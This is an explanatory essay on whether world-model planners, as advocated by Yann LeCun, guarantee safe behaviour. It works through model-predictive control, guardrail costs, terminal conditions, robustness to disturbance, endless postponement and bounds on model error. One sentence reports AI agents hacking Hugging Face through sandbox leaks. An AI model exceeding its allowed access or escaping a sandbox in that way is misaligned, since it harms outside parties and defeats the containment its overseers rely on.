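# Does planning with a learned world model guarantee what an agent does?

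## How a world-model planner chooses an action, and what it is said to guarantee

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen if an agent takes a given action in a given situation. To choose an action, a planner uses the model to predict the future that would follow from each of many candidate action sequences, scores those futures, and begins the sequence with the best score. Control engineers have planned this way for decades, using equations of motion they wrote by hand. In newer systems, the predictor is a neural network trained on video or records of robots at work.

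Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC is one example. Its developers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions from less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the abstract reprinted in *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects by planning with this model, using a picture of the desired result as the goal. Neither laboratory had supplied any training data.

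The method's best-known advocate is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which develops world models. LeCun says the method makes a system safe as well as competent, because a system that acts only on plans that respect its guardrails is safe by design. Whether that follows depends on how the planner works and what counts as "safe".

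### The planning loop

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes the loop that his later talks build on. For a robot arm that has to put a cup on a tray while a person reaches across the table, one pass through the loop goes as follows.

1. An encoder turns the current observation (the camera image and the joint readings) into a list of numbers that stands for the state of the scene.
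2. The planner proposes a sequence of H actions. H is the horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead.
3. The world model predicts the state after the first action, then takes that prediction as its input and predicts the state after the second, and so on to the end. The chain of predicted states is a rollout.
4. A cost function rates every predicted state, and the planner adds up the costs. The sum is the score, and lower is better.
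5. A search procedure uses the scores to propose better sequences, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the cost stops falling or time runs out.
6. The arm carries out the first K actions of the winning sequence. These are the committed actions.
7. The camera delivers a new image, and the planner discards the rest of the old plan and starts again.

In symbols, with x for the observation, f for the world model, C for the cost and g for a guardrail that takes a value above zero when a state breaks it, the planner solves

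$$
\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=1}^{H} C(\hat s_k)
\quad \text{subject to} \quad
\hat s_0=\mathrm{Enc}(x),\;\; \hat s_k=f(\hat s_{k-1},a_{k-1}),\;\; g(\hat s_k)\le 0 \;\text{ for } k=1,\dots,H
$$

and then carries out the first K of the H actions it has found. The hats mark predicted states. Every quantity in the formula except the observation x comes out of a computation inside the machine.

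Control engineers call this procedure model-predictive control (MPC). If K equals H, the arm runs in open loop, carrying out the whole plan without taking a new observation. With a small K, it runs in closed loop, and the planner can use each new observation to correct earlier errors. In LeCun's paper, the system carries out the first action or the first few. A real run therefore combines the first actions from many plans, and the planner never scores that combined sequence, only each full plan.

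### The search

LeCun leaves the search method open. Gradient descent suits a cost that varies smoothly with the actions. When the cost jumps, the paper suggests dynamic programming, tree search or another method that needs no gradients. A common gradient-free choice is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which the statistician Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s to estimate the probability of rare events. CEM requires only that the planner can score a sequence of actions.

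CEM keeps a bell curve for every number that the planner has to choose. An arm with seven joints and a horizon of 15 steps has 105 such numbers, each with its own mean μ and spread σ. The planner draws N sequences from these curves, rolls each one out and scores it. It keeps the M sequences with the lowest cost, known as the elites, and fits the curves to them:

$$
\mu_j \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{elites}} a_j^{(i)}, \qquad
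\sigma_j^2 \leftarrow \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{elites}} \bigl(a_j^{(i)}-\mu_j\bigr)^2
$$

The planner draws the next batch of sequences from the new curves, so this batch is closer to the good sequences from the last one. After a few rounds the curves are narrow, and the planner chooses either their mean or the best single sequence it has scored. With 500 sequences, five rounds and a horizon of 15, the arm's computer runs the world model 37,500 times before the arm moves.

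CEM uses only the scores to guide its search, so if the world model wrongly predicts that some odd movement has a low cost, each round will shift more samples towards that movement. The guardrail's effect also depends on how the programmer codes it. The programmer can reject every sequence that breaks the guardrail, or can add a penalty to the cost, in which case the search may still choose such a sequence if the rest of its cost is low enough. The safety claim depends heavily on which of these LeCun means.

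### The claim

In the 2022 paper, safety sits inside the cost function, which is a weighted sum of two groups of terms:

$$
C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)
$$

The IC terms are the "intrinsic cost", which designers hard-wire. For a robot, they might register excessive force, heat or a low battery. The TC terms are the critic, a network that learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification be able to change the intrinsic cost, so that the system's behaviour cannot drift.

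*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides of a lecture at Harvard, uses the term "guardrail". The cost includes a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which LeCun defines as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrail costs apply to the entire predicted trajectory as well as to its end. In a hierarchical version, a high-level planner for a trip from New York University to Paris sets subgoals such as reaching the airport, and a lower level plans how to get down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level. LeCun says that systems of this kind are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and that guardrail objectives "can make them safe by construction".

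LeCun has kept to this position, using nearly the same words in a February 2025 talk in Paris that Language Log transcribes. His slides for an April lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), describe a system that searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails", a phrase that also appears on the AMI Labs website. In a LinkedIn post reported in The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun names subservience to humans and empathy as possible guardrails, along with many low-level rules such as "Don't run people over".

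Fine-tuning adjusts a language model on examples of good answers, but the good behaviour may not carry over to prompts nobody tried. A planner with a guardrail, by contrast, tests the specific action in its specific situation each time it acts. LeCun supports this contrast in the Harvard slides with a calculation. If each word that a language model produces has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n words is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01 and n = 100, that is about 37%.

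The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nothing later repairs them. Language models evidently do better than these assumptions imply, since LeCun's own 2026 slides open with AI that writes code and wins at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The calculation also applies to world models. The same slides describe the world model as running "auto-regressively", meaning that each prediction feeds the next, so errors can accumulate along a rollout as they can along a sentence. Replanning starts a new rollout every K steps, but errors can still accumulate within each rollout, which is what the guardrail checks.

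In the 2022 formula, a guardrail is one term in a sum, so the other terms can outweigh it. Suppose the arm can reach the tray by a direct path that brushes the person's hand, with a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 5, or by a detour that touches nothing, with a task cost of 8. The totals are 7 and 8, so the planner takes the direct path. Doubling the guardrail's weight would make it choose the detour, but with a long enough detour it would choose the direct path again. The paper also lets a module called the configurator set the weights u from task to task, so a guardrail's influence on the decision can change even though the term itself is immutable.

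The phrase "subject to safety guardrails" suggests something stronger, that the guardrail is a hard constraint, as in the formula for the planning loop above. The planner then rejects every action sequence whose predicted rollout violates the guardrail, however well the sequence does on the task. The claim should be tested in this stronger form.

LeCun also addresses the problem that nobody can predict the world exactly. In the Harvard slides, the world model takes an extra input z, a latent variable representing what the observation leaves uncertain, such as which way the person's hand will move next. Different values of z give different rollouts for the same actions. The planner can sample z or sweep it through a set, and LeCun notes that planning "can be done for worst case or average case". An average-case planner ranks a sequence by its mean cost over the values of z. A worst-case planner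 ranks it by the highest cost that any value of z produces, and with a hard guardrail it keeps only sequences that satisfy the guardrail for every value. This is the most cautious version of the proposal, but it protects only against futures represented in the set of z values, so it does not account for a hand movement that none of those values represents.

LeCun says the architecture as a whole "is identical to Model Predictive Control" (MPC). The 2022 paper is a little more careful, stating that theoverall design differs from classical optimal control in that its world model and cost function are learned. As a form of MPC, the design can draw on a long engineering record, but whatever control theorists have established about how MPC can break its own constraints also applies to it.

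LeCun's recent comments on AI accidents have little bearing on guardrail objectives. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he called a run of incidents, including the hacking of the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, "totally preventable". He blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test agents. A sandbox is a barrier around an agent, while guardrail objectives are part of how the agent picks its actions, so these incidents did not test those objectives.

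### What has to hold for the constraint to carry over

The constraint in the formula applies to predicted states. For it to say anything about real ones, five conditions have to hold.

For the guarantee to hold, the model must correctly predict what the guardrail measures for the plan the planner selects, and good average accuracy does not ensure this. LeCun's Harvard slides list "planning with inaccurate world models" among the open problems and note that one must prevent bad plans in uncertain parts of the space. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, LeCun says that accurate, detailed predictions get harder the further ahead they reach. His remedy is to predict in an abstract representation that drops the unpredictable details. That should help with long horizons, but it limits safety because a guardrail can constrain only what the representation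 keeps. If the encoder has dropped the person's fingers as noise, no rule about fingers can work. LeCun also tells Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which would let a planner avoid plans it cannot assess.

The score has to measure what people want. Somebody has to write or train a function that turns a rule like "Don't run people over" into a cost computed from a list of numbers. The critic, which estimates the cost of events beyond the end of the rollout, is a trained network with errors of its own. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* disputes at length whether anyone knows what to put into the hard-wired part. In the slides, LeCun proposes to solve the alignment problem by trial and error and by testing in sandboxes. That is a reasonable way to develop a machine,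 but it means that the quality of the guardrails has to be established by testing and does not follow from the architecture.

The search then has to find a good plan. Five hundred samples are very few in a space of 105 dimensions, and LeCun himself tells Manyika that most interesting search problems are intractable. If the guardrail is a soft penalty, a weak search may return a plan that breaks it even though a better plan exists. If the guardrail is a hard constraint, the search may find no acceptable plan, and the arm still has to do something in the next tenth of a second. Stopping is a sensible fallback for an arm above a table but a poor one for an aircraft. A hard constraint also makes the cost jump at its boundary, and LeCun's paper says gradient methods struggle with such jumps.

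The machine has to carry out the same actions that the planner scored. Motors lag, and software between the planner and the motors may smooth or clip the commands, so the actions can differ. CEM can also cause a difference before any motor turns. Suppose half of the elites pass the person's hand on the left and half on the right. Their mean goes through the hand, and if the planner returns the mean without rolling it out, the machine carries out a sequence that the planner never scored. Further rounds usually settle on one side, but a planner short of time may stop before they do.

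LeCun's own design has a larger gap. Planning is slow, so the 2022 paper proposes training a fast policy network to imitate the planner's choices and letting it act alone in what LeCun calls Mode-1, which "does not make use of the world model nor of the cost". Once a skill has passed from the planner into the policy network, it runs without any guardrail check at the moment of action. Safety then depends on how well the network imitates a careful planner in new situations, and LeCun makes the same complaint about fine-tuning.

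Finally, the guarantee requires that nothing bad happen after the planning horizon. Consider a car travelling at 30 metres per second whose brakes can slow it by 6 metres per second every second. It needs 75 metres to stop, but a planner with a two-second horizon looks only 60 metres ahead at that speed. If a wall is 65 metres away, every rollout at constant speed is free of collisions and passes the guardrail, yet even if the car braked fully now, it would hit the wall at about 11 metres per second. This can happen even when the prediction, the guardrail and the search all work correctly. Control engineers deal with such cases by adding a terminal condition, a requirement on the last state of the plan, such as that the car can still stop safely from there.

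Under MPC, the conditions must hold every time the agent replans, because each new plan starts from the state the last executed actions led to. An early plan can satisfy the guardrail but lead to a state from which no later plan can satisfy it.

### What a guarantee can be about

People who call a planner safe may mean quite different things. In the table, ŝ is a predicted state, s is a real state, R is the return (the total reward of a run), R* is the best average return any policy could reach, and T is the length of the run.

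| What the guarantee covers | In symbols | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted trajectory | g(ŝₖ) ≤ 0 for k = 1, …, H | Any violation in reality |
| The real run | g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step t, for every disturbance in a stated set | Violations when a disturbance falls outside the set |
| Average return | E[R] ≥ R* − ε | Rare but severe violations |
| Probability of a violation | P(g(sₜ) > 0 for some t ≤ T) ≤ δ | Violations in a share δ of runs |

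If a planner has a hard constraint and refuses to act when it finds no acceptable plan, its predicted trajectory is guaranteed by construction to satisfy that constraint. "Controllable and safe by design" sounds like a guarantee about what happens when the agent actually runs. That guarantee also requires the five conditions to hold, or proved limits on how far each can fail.

Much of the theory of learning agents concerns average return, but an agent with a high average can still have a bad safety record. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for every run without an accident and nothing for a run in which it hits someone. If it hits someone once in a hundred runs, it averages 99 points, only 1% below the maximum. A planner designed to maximize average return aims for this sort of result unless its designers make the penalty for an accident very large.

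Probabilistic guarantees are closer to what a regulator would ask for, but a small risk per decision can add up to a large risk per run. Suppose a planner has a proved chance of at most 0.001 of breaking the guardrail at any one decision, and it makes 1,000 decisions in a run. Adding up the chances gives a bound of 1 for the whole run, which rules out nothing. If the violations were independent and each had exactly that chance, about 63% of runs would contain at least one. The guarantee also has to specify which situations the probability covers, because a bound that holds on average over a test set may be far too optimistic for the situations the planner steers itself into.

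## What can be proved when the model is exact

Suppose that a planner's world model predicts perfectly, its score measures the right thing, its search always finds the best plan, and the machine carries out exactly the actions that the planner scored. Four of the five conditions for a guardrail to hold in reality are then met, but the fifth, that nothing bad happens after the planning horizon, may still fail. Control engineers call this idealised case nominal MPC. They have shown that a planner with a perfect model can still drive into a trap, move away from its goal or put off a reward forever, and they have worked out what to add to the planning problem to prevent these failures.

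### A car that looks two steps ahead

A car on a straight track has position x and speed v. At each step the planner changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves by its new speed. The car must never go beyond x = 20. The planner looks two steps ahead, discards every plan that crosses the limit and picks the remaining plan that takes the car furthest. It replans after every step.

From rest at 0, the best plan is to accelerate twice, which would bring the car to 3. The car takes the first step of that plan and reaches (x, v) = (1, 1). Accelerating twice is still the best plan the next three times it plans, so the car passes through (3, 2) and (6, 3) to (10, 4). From there, accelerating twice would take it to 21, so the planner discards that plan. The best remaining plan is to accelerate once and then hold the speed at 5, which ends at exactly 20. The car takes the first step and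 reaches (15, 5).

From (15, 5) no plan stays within the limit. Braking as hard as it can, the car slows to 4 and then 3, which takes it to 19 and then 22. If it keeps braking, it stops at 25. Yet every plan the car started on respected the limit, and each step took the car exactly where the model predicted. Following the last plan to its end would not have helped, since that plan reaches 20 at a speed of 5.

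The remedy is a terminal condition. A car that brakes fully from speed v still covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2. The planner therefore accepts only plans whose last state satisfies

$$
x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2}\le 20 .
$$

The table follows both planners from rest at 0. Each entry gives a position and a speed.

| Step | Without the condition: car reaches | Plan would end at | With the condition: car reaches | Plan would end at |
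|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 2) | (6, 3) | (3, 2) | (6, 3) |
| 3 | (6, 3) | (10, 4) | (6, 3) | (10, 4) |
| 4 | (10, 4) | (15, 5) | (10, 4) | (14, 4) |
| 5 | (15, 5) | (20, 5) | (14, 4) | (17, 3) |
| 6 | no plan | – | (17, 3) | (19, 2) |
| 7 | | | (19, 2) | (20, 1) |
| 8 | | | (20, 1) | (20, 0) |
| 9 | | | (20, 0) | (20, 0) |

The condition first matters at (6, 3). Accelerating twice from there would bring the car to (15, 5), and braking would then carry it another 10, to 25. The planner instead accelerates once, holds the speed at 4 for one step, and then brakes until the car stops at exactly 20.

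A third step of look-ahead would also have let this car stop in time, but only because the limit is so near. With the limit at 50, a three-step planner without the terminal condition accelerates to (28, 7), where every best plan begins by holding the speed or raising it. Holding it leads to (35, 7), from which the car cannot stop before 56, and raising it leads to (36, 8), from which it cannot stop before 64.

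### Recursive feasibility

A planning problem is feasible at a state if at least one plan satisfies all the constraints. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) defines recursive feasibility as the existence of a set of states where the problem is always feasible and the first action of the best plan always leads to a state in the set. A planner that starts inside such a set will always find a plan. The two-step car without its terminal condition lacks this property, because (10, 4) is feasible but its successor (15, 5) is not.

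Without recursive feasibility, a planner with a hard guardrail may eventually reject every plan while the car it controls is still moving.

Engineers usually prepare for the case where no plan satisfies every constraint by softening some of the constraints. *Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017), a standard textbook, distinguishes limits on the controls from limits on the state. Physics enforces limits on the controls, since a valve cannot open beyond fully open. Limits on the state are "usually desirables", and disturbances may make them impossible to meet. Practitioners therefore often let the planner exceed a state limit by some amount ε and add a penalty for ε to the cost. The planner then always has a plan, but the plan is no longer guaranteed to respect the limit.

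To keep the guardrail hard, the designer needs a terminal set from which the system can always continue. Every state in the set must allow some permitted action that leads to another state in the set. Grüne calls such a set viable, and the textbook calls it control invariant. The car's terminal set passes this test. Braking from (x, v) leads to (x + v − 1, v − 1), and

$$
(x+v-1)+\frac{(v-1)(v-2)}{2}=x+\frac{v(v-1)}{2},
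$$

so the quantity on the left of the terminal condition does not change. At v = 0 the car can simply stay where it is.

### Why the optimal cost falls

A system can stay feasible without reaching its target, so control theorists also want to prove stability. A stable system converges to the target state, and if it starts close to the target, it stays close. The standard proof establishes both feasibility and stability with one construction.

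Let C(s, a) be the cost of taking action a in state s. It is zero when the system rests at the target and positive at every other state. Let F be a terminal cost on the last state of the plan and Ω the terminal set. The planner's lowest achievable cost from state s₀ is

$$
V(s_0)=\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} C(s_k,a_k)+F(s_H),\qquad s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k),\quad s_H\in\Omega ,
$$

with every state and action also subject to its own limits. The designer must choose F and Ω so that each state s in Ω has a safe terminal action ā with

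$$
f(s,\bar a)\in\Omega\qquad\text{and}\qquad F(f(s,\bar a))\le F(s)-C(s,\bar a).
$$

In words, the safe action keeps the system in Ω and lowers the terminal cost by at least the cost of the action itself.

The proof then takes four steps.

1. The planner finds the best plan a₀, …, a_{H−1} and carries out a₀. Because the model is exact, the system arrives at the predicted state s₁.
2. Drop a₀ from the old plan and append the safe action ā at the end. The new sequence a₁, …, a_{H−1}, ā passes through states that the old plan had already checked, plus one more state that lies in Ω. It satisfies every constraint, so the planning problem at s₁ is feasible.
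3. Compare the costs. The shifted plan no longer pays C(s₀, a₀) or F(s_H), and it pays C(s_H, ā) + F(f(s_H, ā)) instead. By the condition on F, the new terms add up to at most F(s_H), so the shifted plan costs at most V(s₀) − C(s₀, a₀).
4. The planner picks the best plan at s₁, which cannot cost more than the shifted one. Therefore

$$
V(s_1)\le V(s_0)-C(s_0,a_0).
$$

At each step V falls by at least the cost of that step, and it cannot fall below zero, so the costs along the real run add up to at most V(s₀). The costs must then shrink towards zero, which forces the state towards the target. Mathematicians call V a Lyapunov function. Rawlings and colleagues compare it to the energy in a mechanical system, which friction reduces until the system comes to rest. To prove that a system starting near the target also stays near it, one must also show that V is small near the target.

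The car's run illustrates step 2. At (6, 3), the planner with the terminal condition chose to accelerate once and then hold its speed, ending at (14, 4). Shifting that plan and appending a braking step gives "hold, then brake" at (10, 4), which is the plan the car adopted. The careless planner's last plan ended at (20, 5), where there is no safe action to append.

This proof also settles part of the worry about weak search, because the planner does not need the best plan at every step, only a feasible one that scores at least as well as the shifted plan. Rawlings and colleagues describe a scheme that starts each search from the shifted plan and returns it if the search finds nothing better. They prove that this scheme is stable too, provided that an extra rule stops the planner from keeping a plan with a needlessly poor score near the target. A planner that uses the cross-entropy method could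 also keep the shifted plan among its candidates, but this helps only if a suitable terminal set exists.

### Choosing the terminal cost and set

According to Grüne, *Constrained model predictive control* (Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues, 2000) was probably the first paper to develop the conditions for this proof systematically. The simplest way to meet them is to require every plan to end exactly at the target, with F equal to zero. The safe terminal action is then to stay there. This makes the proof easy, but the planner can start only from states from which the target can be reached within H steps.

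Designers often prefer a larger set. They find a simple feedback rule that works near the target, then let F be the cost of following that rule forever and Ω be a region in which the rule never breaks a constraint. The condition on F holds with equality, because the cost of following the rule is the cost of the next action plus the cost of following it afterward. Many newer planners replace F with a learned value function. The proof covers them only if the learned function satisfies the inequality at every state in Ω, and good average accuracy does not establish that.

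Leaving out a suitable terminal cost can do harm even where there are no constraints to break. Rawlings and colleagues construct an example whose state consists of two numbers, p and q, with one control a:

$$
p' = \tfrac43 p-\tfrac23 q+a,\qquad q' = p .
$$

With a = 0, any deviation from zero dies out on its own. The cost mainly penalises the square of q − ⅔p, with weights of 0.001 on the size of the state and of the control. A planner with this exact model and a horizon of 5 destabilises the system, and deviations grow by about 31% per step. With a horizon of 7 they shrink by about 1% per step, and with an infinite horizon by about a third.

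The instability comes from the cost function. To hold q − ⅔p at zero, the planner has to let p grow by half at every step. Over five steps this growth adds almost nothing to the cost, because the weight on the size of the state is so small. Over a longer horizon it adds more than holding q − ⅔p at zero saves. The planner minimises the cost it was given at every step, and the state grows without bound as a result.

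### Long horizons without terminal conditions

Many practical planners have no terminal set, and researchers who build learned world models rarely know enough about their systems to construct one. Grüne shows that a long enough horizon can take its place, provided that the system can get to its target cheaply. Suppose that from every state, and for every horizon, the lowest total cost is at most γ times the lowest cost of a single step from that state. Instead of the full decrease of V, one can then prove a weaker one,

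$$
V(s_1)\le V(s_0)-\alpha\,C(s_0,a_0),\qquad
\alpha = 1-\frac{(\gamma-1)^H}{\gamma^{H-1}-(\gamma-1)^{H-1}},
$$

which is Grüne's formula for the case in which γ is the same for all horizons. Stability follows whenever α is above zero. For γ = 2 that takes a horizon of 3, for γ = 5 a horizon of 9, and for γ = 10 a horizon of 23.

The same α limits the total cost of the real run to at most 1/α times the lowest possible cost over an infinite future. With γ = 5, this bound is about five times the optimum for a horizon of 9, and about 6% above the optimum for a horizon of 20.

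Constraints on the state complicate this. The most direct argument requires every permitted state to have a permitted successor. The car's track doesn't meet this requirement, because (20, 5) is within the limit but every action from there crosses it. Grüne describes the requirement as very difficult to check in general. Another argument applies when the cost measures distance to a target. In that case, the set of starting states from which the planner stays feasible grows with the horizon. For linear systems with convex constraints, *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints* (Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann) relates this growth to the viability kernel, the set of all states from which the system can respect its constraints forever. If the horizon is long enough, the planner stays feasible from any closed and bounded region strictly inside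 the kernel.

The horizon length needed depends on the region. Without a value for γ, or a substitute for it, a designer knows that some horizon is long enough but not whether the chosen one is. The car with its limit at 50 shows that a horizon that works in one test can fail on a longer track.

All these stability results also assume a cost that is lowest at the target. A planner that maximises profit or reward, which engineers call economic MPC, may have no such target, and the guarantees for it are weaker. Rawlings and colleagues show that if every plan must end at a chosen steady state, the long-run average cost is no worse than the cost of staying at that state. However, the system need not settle there. Some systems perform better on average when they oscillate, and one should expect the planner to drive these away from even a stable steady state. Proving convergence requires a further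 property, strict dissipativity, which roughly means that the system loses something whenever it is away from the steady state.

### When the smallest disturbance is too much

The stability proof assumes that the system arrives exactly at s₁, and even a tiny error can do serious harm. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) describes nonlinear MPC that is stable without disturbances but fails under disturbances of any size, however small. *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) traces such failures to constraints on the state, or to terminal constraints combined with short horizons. The planner may still find a plan at every step while the disturbances keep the system away from the target.

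An example in this style is small enough to work by hand. The state is again a pair of numbers (p, q), and r = √(p² + q²) is its distance from the target at (0, 0). A control u between 0 and 1 moves the state to

$$
p' = p\,(1-u),\qquad q' = r\,u .
$$

The planner minimizes the sum of p² + q² + u² over two steps, and every plan must end at the target. If p is not zero, the only plan that does so is u = 1, which sets p to zero, followed by u = 0, which sets q to zero. If p is already zero, the best plan starts with u = 0.

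From (3, 4), the planner applies u = 1 and the state becomes (0, 5). It then applies u = 0 and reaches the target. If a disturbance adds 0.001 to p after every step, the first action leads to (0.001, 5) instead. Because p is not zero, the planner applies u = 1 again, and the state stays at a distance of 5 from the target. This repeats forever, even though at every step the planner has a valid plan that reaches the target in two moves. A disturbance of a billionth would have the same effect.

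The failure happens because the lowest cost V jumps at p = 0. V is 51 at (3, 4) and 25 at (0, 5), so the first action lowers it by 26, as the proof requires. But V is also about 51 at (0.001, 5), so the disturbance undoes the whole decrease by moving the state only 0.001.

Such jumps in the planner's choices are common. Teel, in *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, observes that the feedback that results from MPC is frequently discontinuous, and Rawlings and colleagues show that it can be so even when the model and the cost are both smooth. A jump does not always lead to failure, though, and theorists have found several conditions that rule it out:

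- A linear model with a quadratic cost and constraints made of linear inequalities always tolerates small disturbances.
- So does a nonlinear system with a continuous model if either V or the planner's choice of action varies continuously with the state.
- Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016), in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*, dropped the continuity requirement on V and on the choice of action. The model and the costs must still be continuous, and Ω must consist of all states whose terminal cost is below some threshold. The safe terminal action then moves states on the edge of Ω into its interior, so a slightly disturbed plan still ends inside.

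The lecture slides *Nonlinear model predictive control* (Rawlings, 2025) present the last of these results as the current account, in which the state ends up near the target, within a distance that shrinks as the disturbances do. *Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) derives similar conditions for economic MPC, under which small disturbances neither make the planning problem infeasible nor cause large losses in performance.

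The result by Allan and colleagues is limited as a safety guarantee. It shows that some positive level of disturbance is tolerable but doesn't give the level, which could be far below what a real machine experiences. It also softens the constraints on the state because, as Allan and colleagues note, nobody can guarantee that a disturbed system will satisfy hard ones. Under small disturbances, the system is therefore still guaranteed to converge to the target, but not to stay within the state constraints along the way.

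In the car example, the braking condition holds with equality from (14, 4) onwards, so if a gust of wind pushes the car forward by 0.1, no plan can keep it within the limit. Robust MPC leaves a margin for such disturbances.

Replanning more often can make an agent less tolerant of measurement noise. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has to switch its choice at some position in between. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues) points out that in such problems the tolerance to measurement noise vanishes as the time between decisions shrinks. Suppose the robot sidesteps at one metre per second. If it decides every tenth of a second, it has moved ten centimetres to the left before it measures its position again, and a measurement error has to exceed that to make the right-hand route look better. If it decides every hundredth of a second, an error of just over one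 centimetre is enough. The robot may then switch back and forth while it drives towards the obstacle.

### Endless postponement

A planner can also fail without any constraint, disturbance or error. Suppose a prize is worth 1 at step 1, 2 at step 2 and so on, and the planner can collect it only once. With a five-step horizon, the best plan at step 1 is to wait four times and collect 5 at step 5. The planner waits once, then replans over steps 2 to 6. The best plan is now to collect 6 at step 6, so it waits again. Every new plan puts off collecting the prize until its fifth step, so the planner never collects it. The actual return stays at zero even though the planned reward rises by 1 at each step.

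If the planner committed to all five actions before replanning, it would earn 5. If it committed to four, it would still earn nothing.

The stability proof excludes this behaviour because every step spent away from the target has a positive cost, and V has to fall by at least that much. In this example, waiting has zero cost. At step 2 the planner could still follow the shifted plan and collect 5 at step 5, but it switches to a plan that looks better only because the horizon has moved.

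Economists call a planner time-inconsistent when it changes its plans merely because time has passed. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) analyses this problem for artificial agents. In one example, the reward for stopping grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on, always staying below 1. An agent with a horizon of two steps always prefers to move on now and stop at the next step, so it postpones stopping forever and receives nothing, even though the reward is bounded.

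Their main theorem identifies exactly which agents are free of the problem. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at time k gives to a reward at time t. The agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a number α(k) such that

$$
d(k,t)=\alpha(k)\,d(1,t)\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k .
$$

The relative weights of any two future rewards must not change as time passes. A moving horizon of five steps violates this condition. At time 1 the reward at step 6 has weight 0, at time 2 it has weight 1, and no scaling factor turns 0 into 1. A fixed deadline satisfies the condition. An agent that counts every reward up to step 20 and none after it will collect the prize at step 20. But the designer has to know the deadline in advance.

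If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, the only family that qualifies is the one in which each further step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. With a factor of 0.9, an agent in Lattimore and Hutter's example moves on twice and then stops, for a reward of 3/4. The agent has to apply these weights to the whole future. If it cuts them off at a moving horizon, the step just beyond the horizon goes from zero weight to a positive weight when the horizon moves. A planner with a short horizon can avoid this problem by adding the exact value of everything that follows its last state, which is the ideal version of a terminal cost.

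An agent could also take its own future changes of mind into account. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) describes a smoker who always intends to quit later and so never quits. The suggested remedy, "consistent planning", is to look for a strategy that no future self would want to abandon. For the growing prize, one such strategy is to collect at any step divisible by five. At step 5, the planner expects that if it waits, its later self won't collect until step 10. That is beyond its horizon of steps 5 to 9, so it collects the prize of 5 now. An ordinary MPC planner doesn't reason this way, because it scores each plan as if it will follow that plan to the end.

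How often postponement occurs in practice depends on the task. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little, so rounding errors in a discount factor are harmless. They also note that game-playing programs commonly search to a fixed depth but rarely seem to suffer from serious inconsistency, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way. A delivery robot that gets more reward for a fuller load, and no penalty for time spent at the depot, would be more prone to postponement.

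## How errors in a learned model reach the decision

A learned model is never exact, so a plan's predicted return differs from its actual return. Theorists have proved upper bounds on this gap, but the bounds grow quickly with the planning horizon and apply only when the model is accurate wherever the plan might lead. Engineers can usually measure only the model's average accuracy on data they already have, and a planner that compares thousands of plans tends to pick one whose predicted return is too high.

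### From one-step errors to a wrong return

The basic result, the simulation lemma, goes back to Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves a finite-horizon version in a few lines.

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R, and that the model's predicted reward is never wrong by more than e_r. Suppose also that the model never misjudges the probability of any set of next states by more than e_p. Statisticians call this second measure total variation distance. Fix one way of behaving, and let V_t(s) be the average reward it really collects from step t onwards, starting in state s. Let V̂_t(s) be the model's prediction of the same quantity. Each is the reward now plus the average value of the next state:

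$$
V_t=r+PV_{t+1},\qquad \hat V_t=\hat r+\hat P\hat V_{t+1},
$$

where P and P̂ average over the real and the predicted next states. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$
V_t-\hat V_t=(r-\hat r)+(P-\hat P)\hat V_{t+1}+P\,(V_{t+1}-\hat V_{t+1}).
$$

The first term is at most e_r. In the second, the model has put at most e_p of the probability on the wrong states, and a wrong state can change the predicted value by at most the reward still to come, which is (H − t − 1)R. The third term is the same gap one step later. Applying the equation again at every later step and adding up, one finds that the predicted return Ĵ and the real return J satisfy

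$$
|J-\hat J|\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\bigl[e_r+(H-t-1)R\,e_p\bigr]\;=\;H e_r+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R\,e_p .
$$

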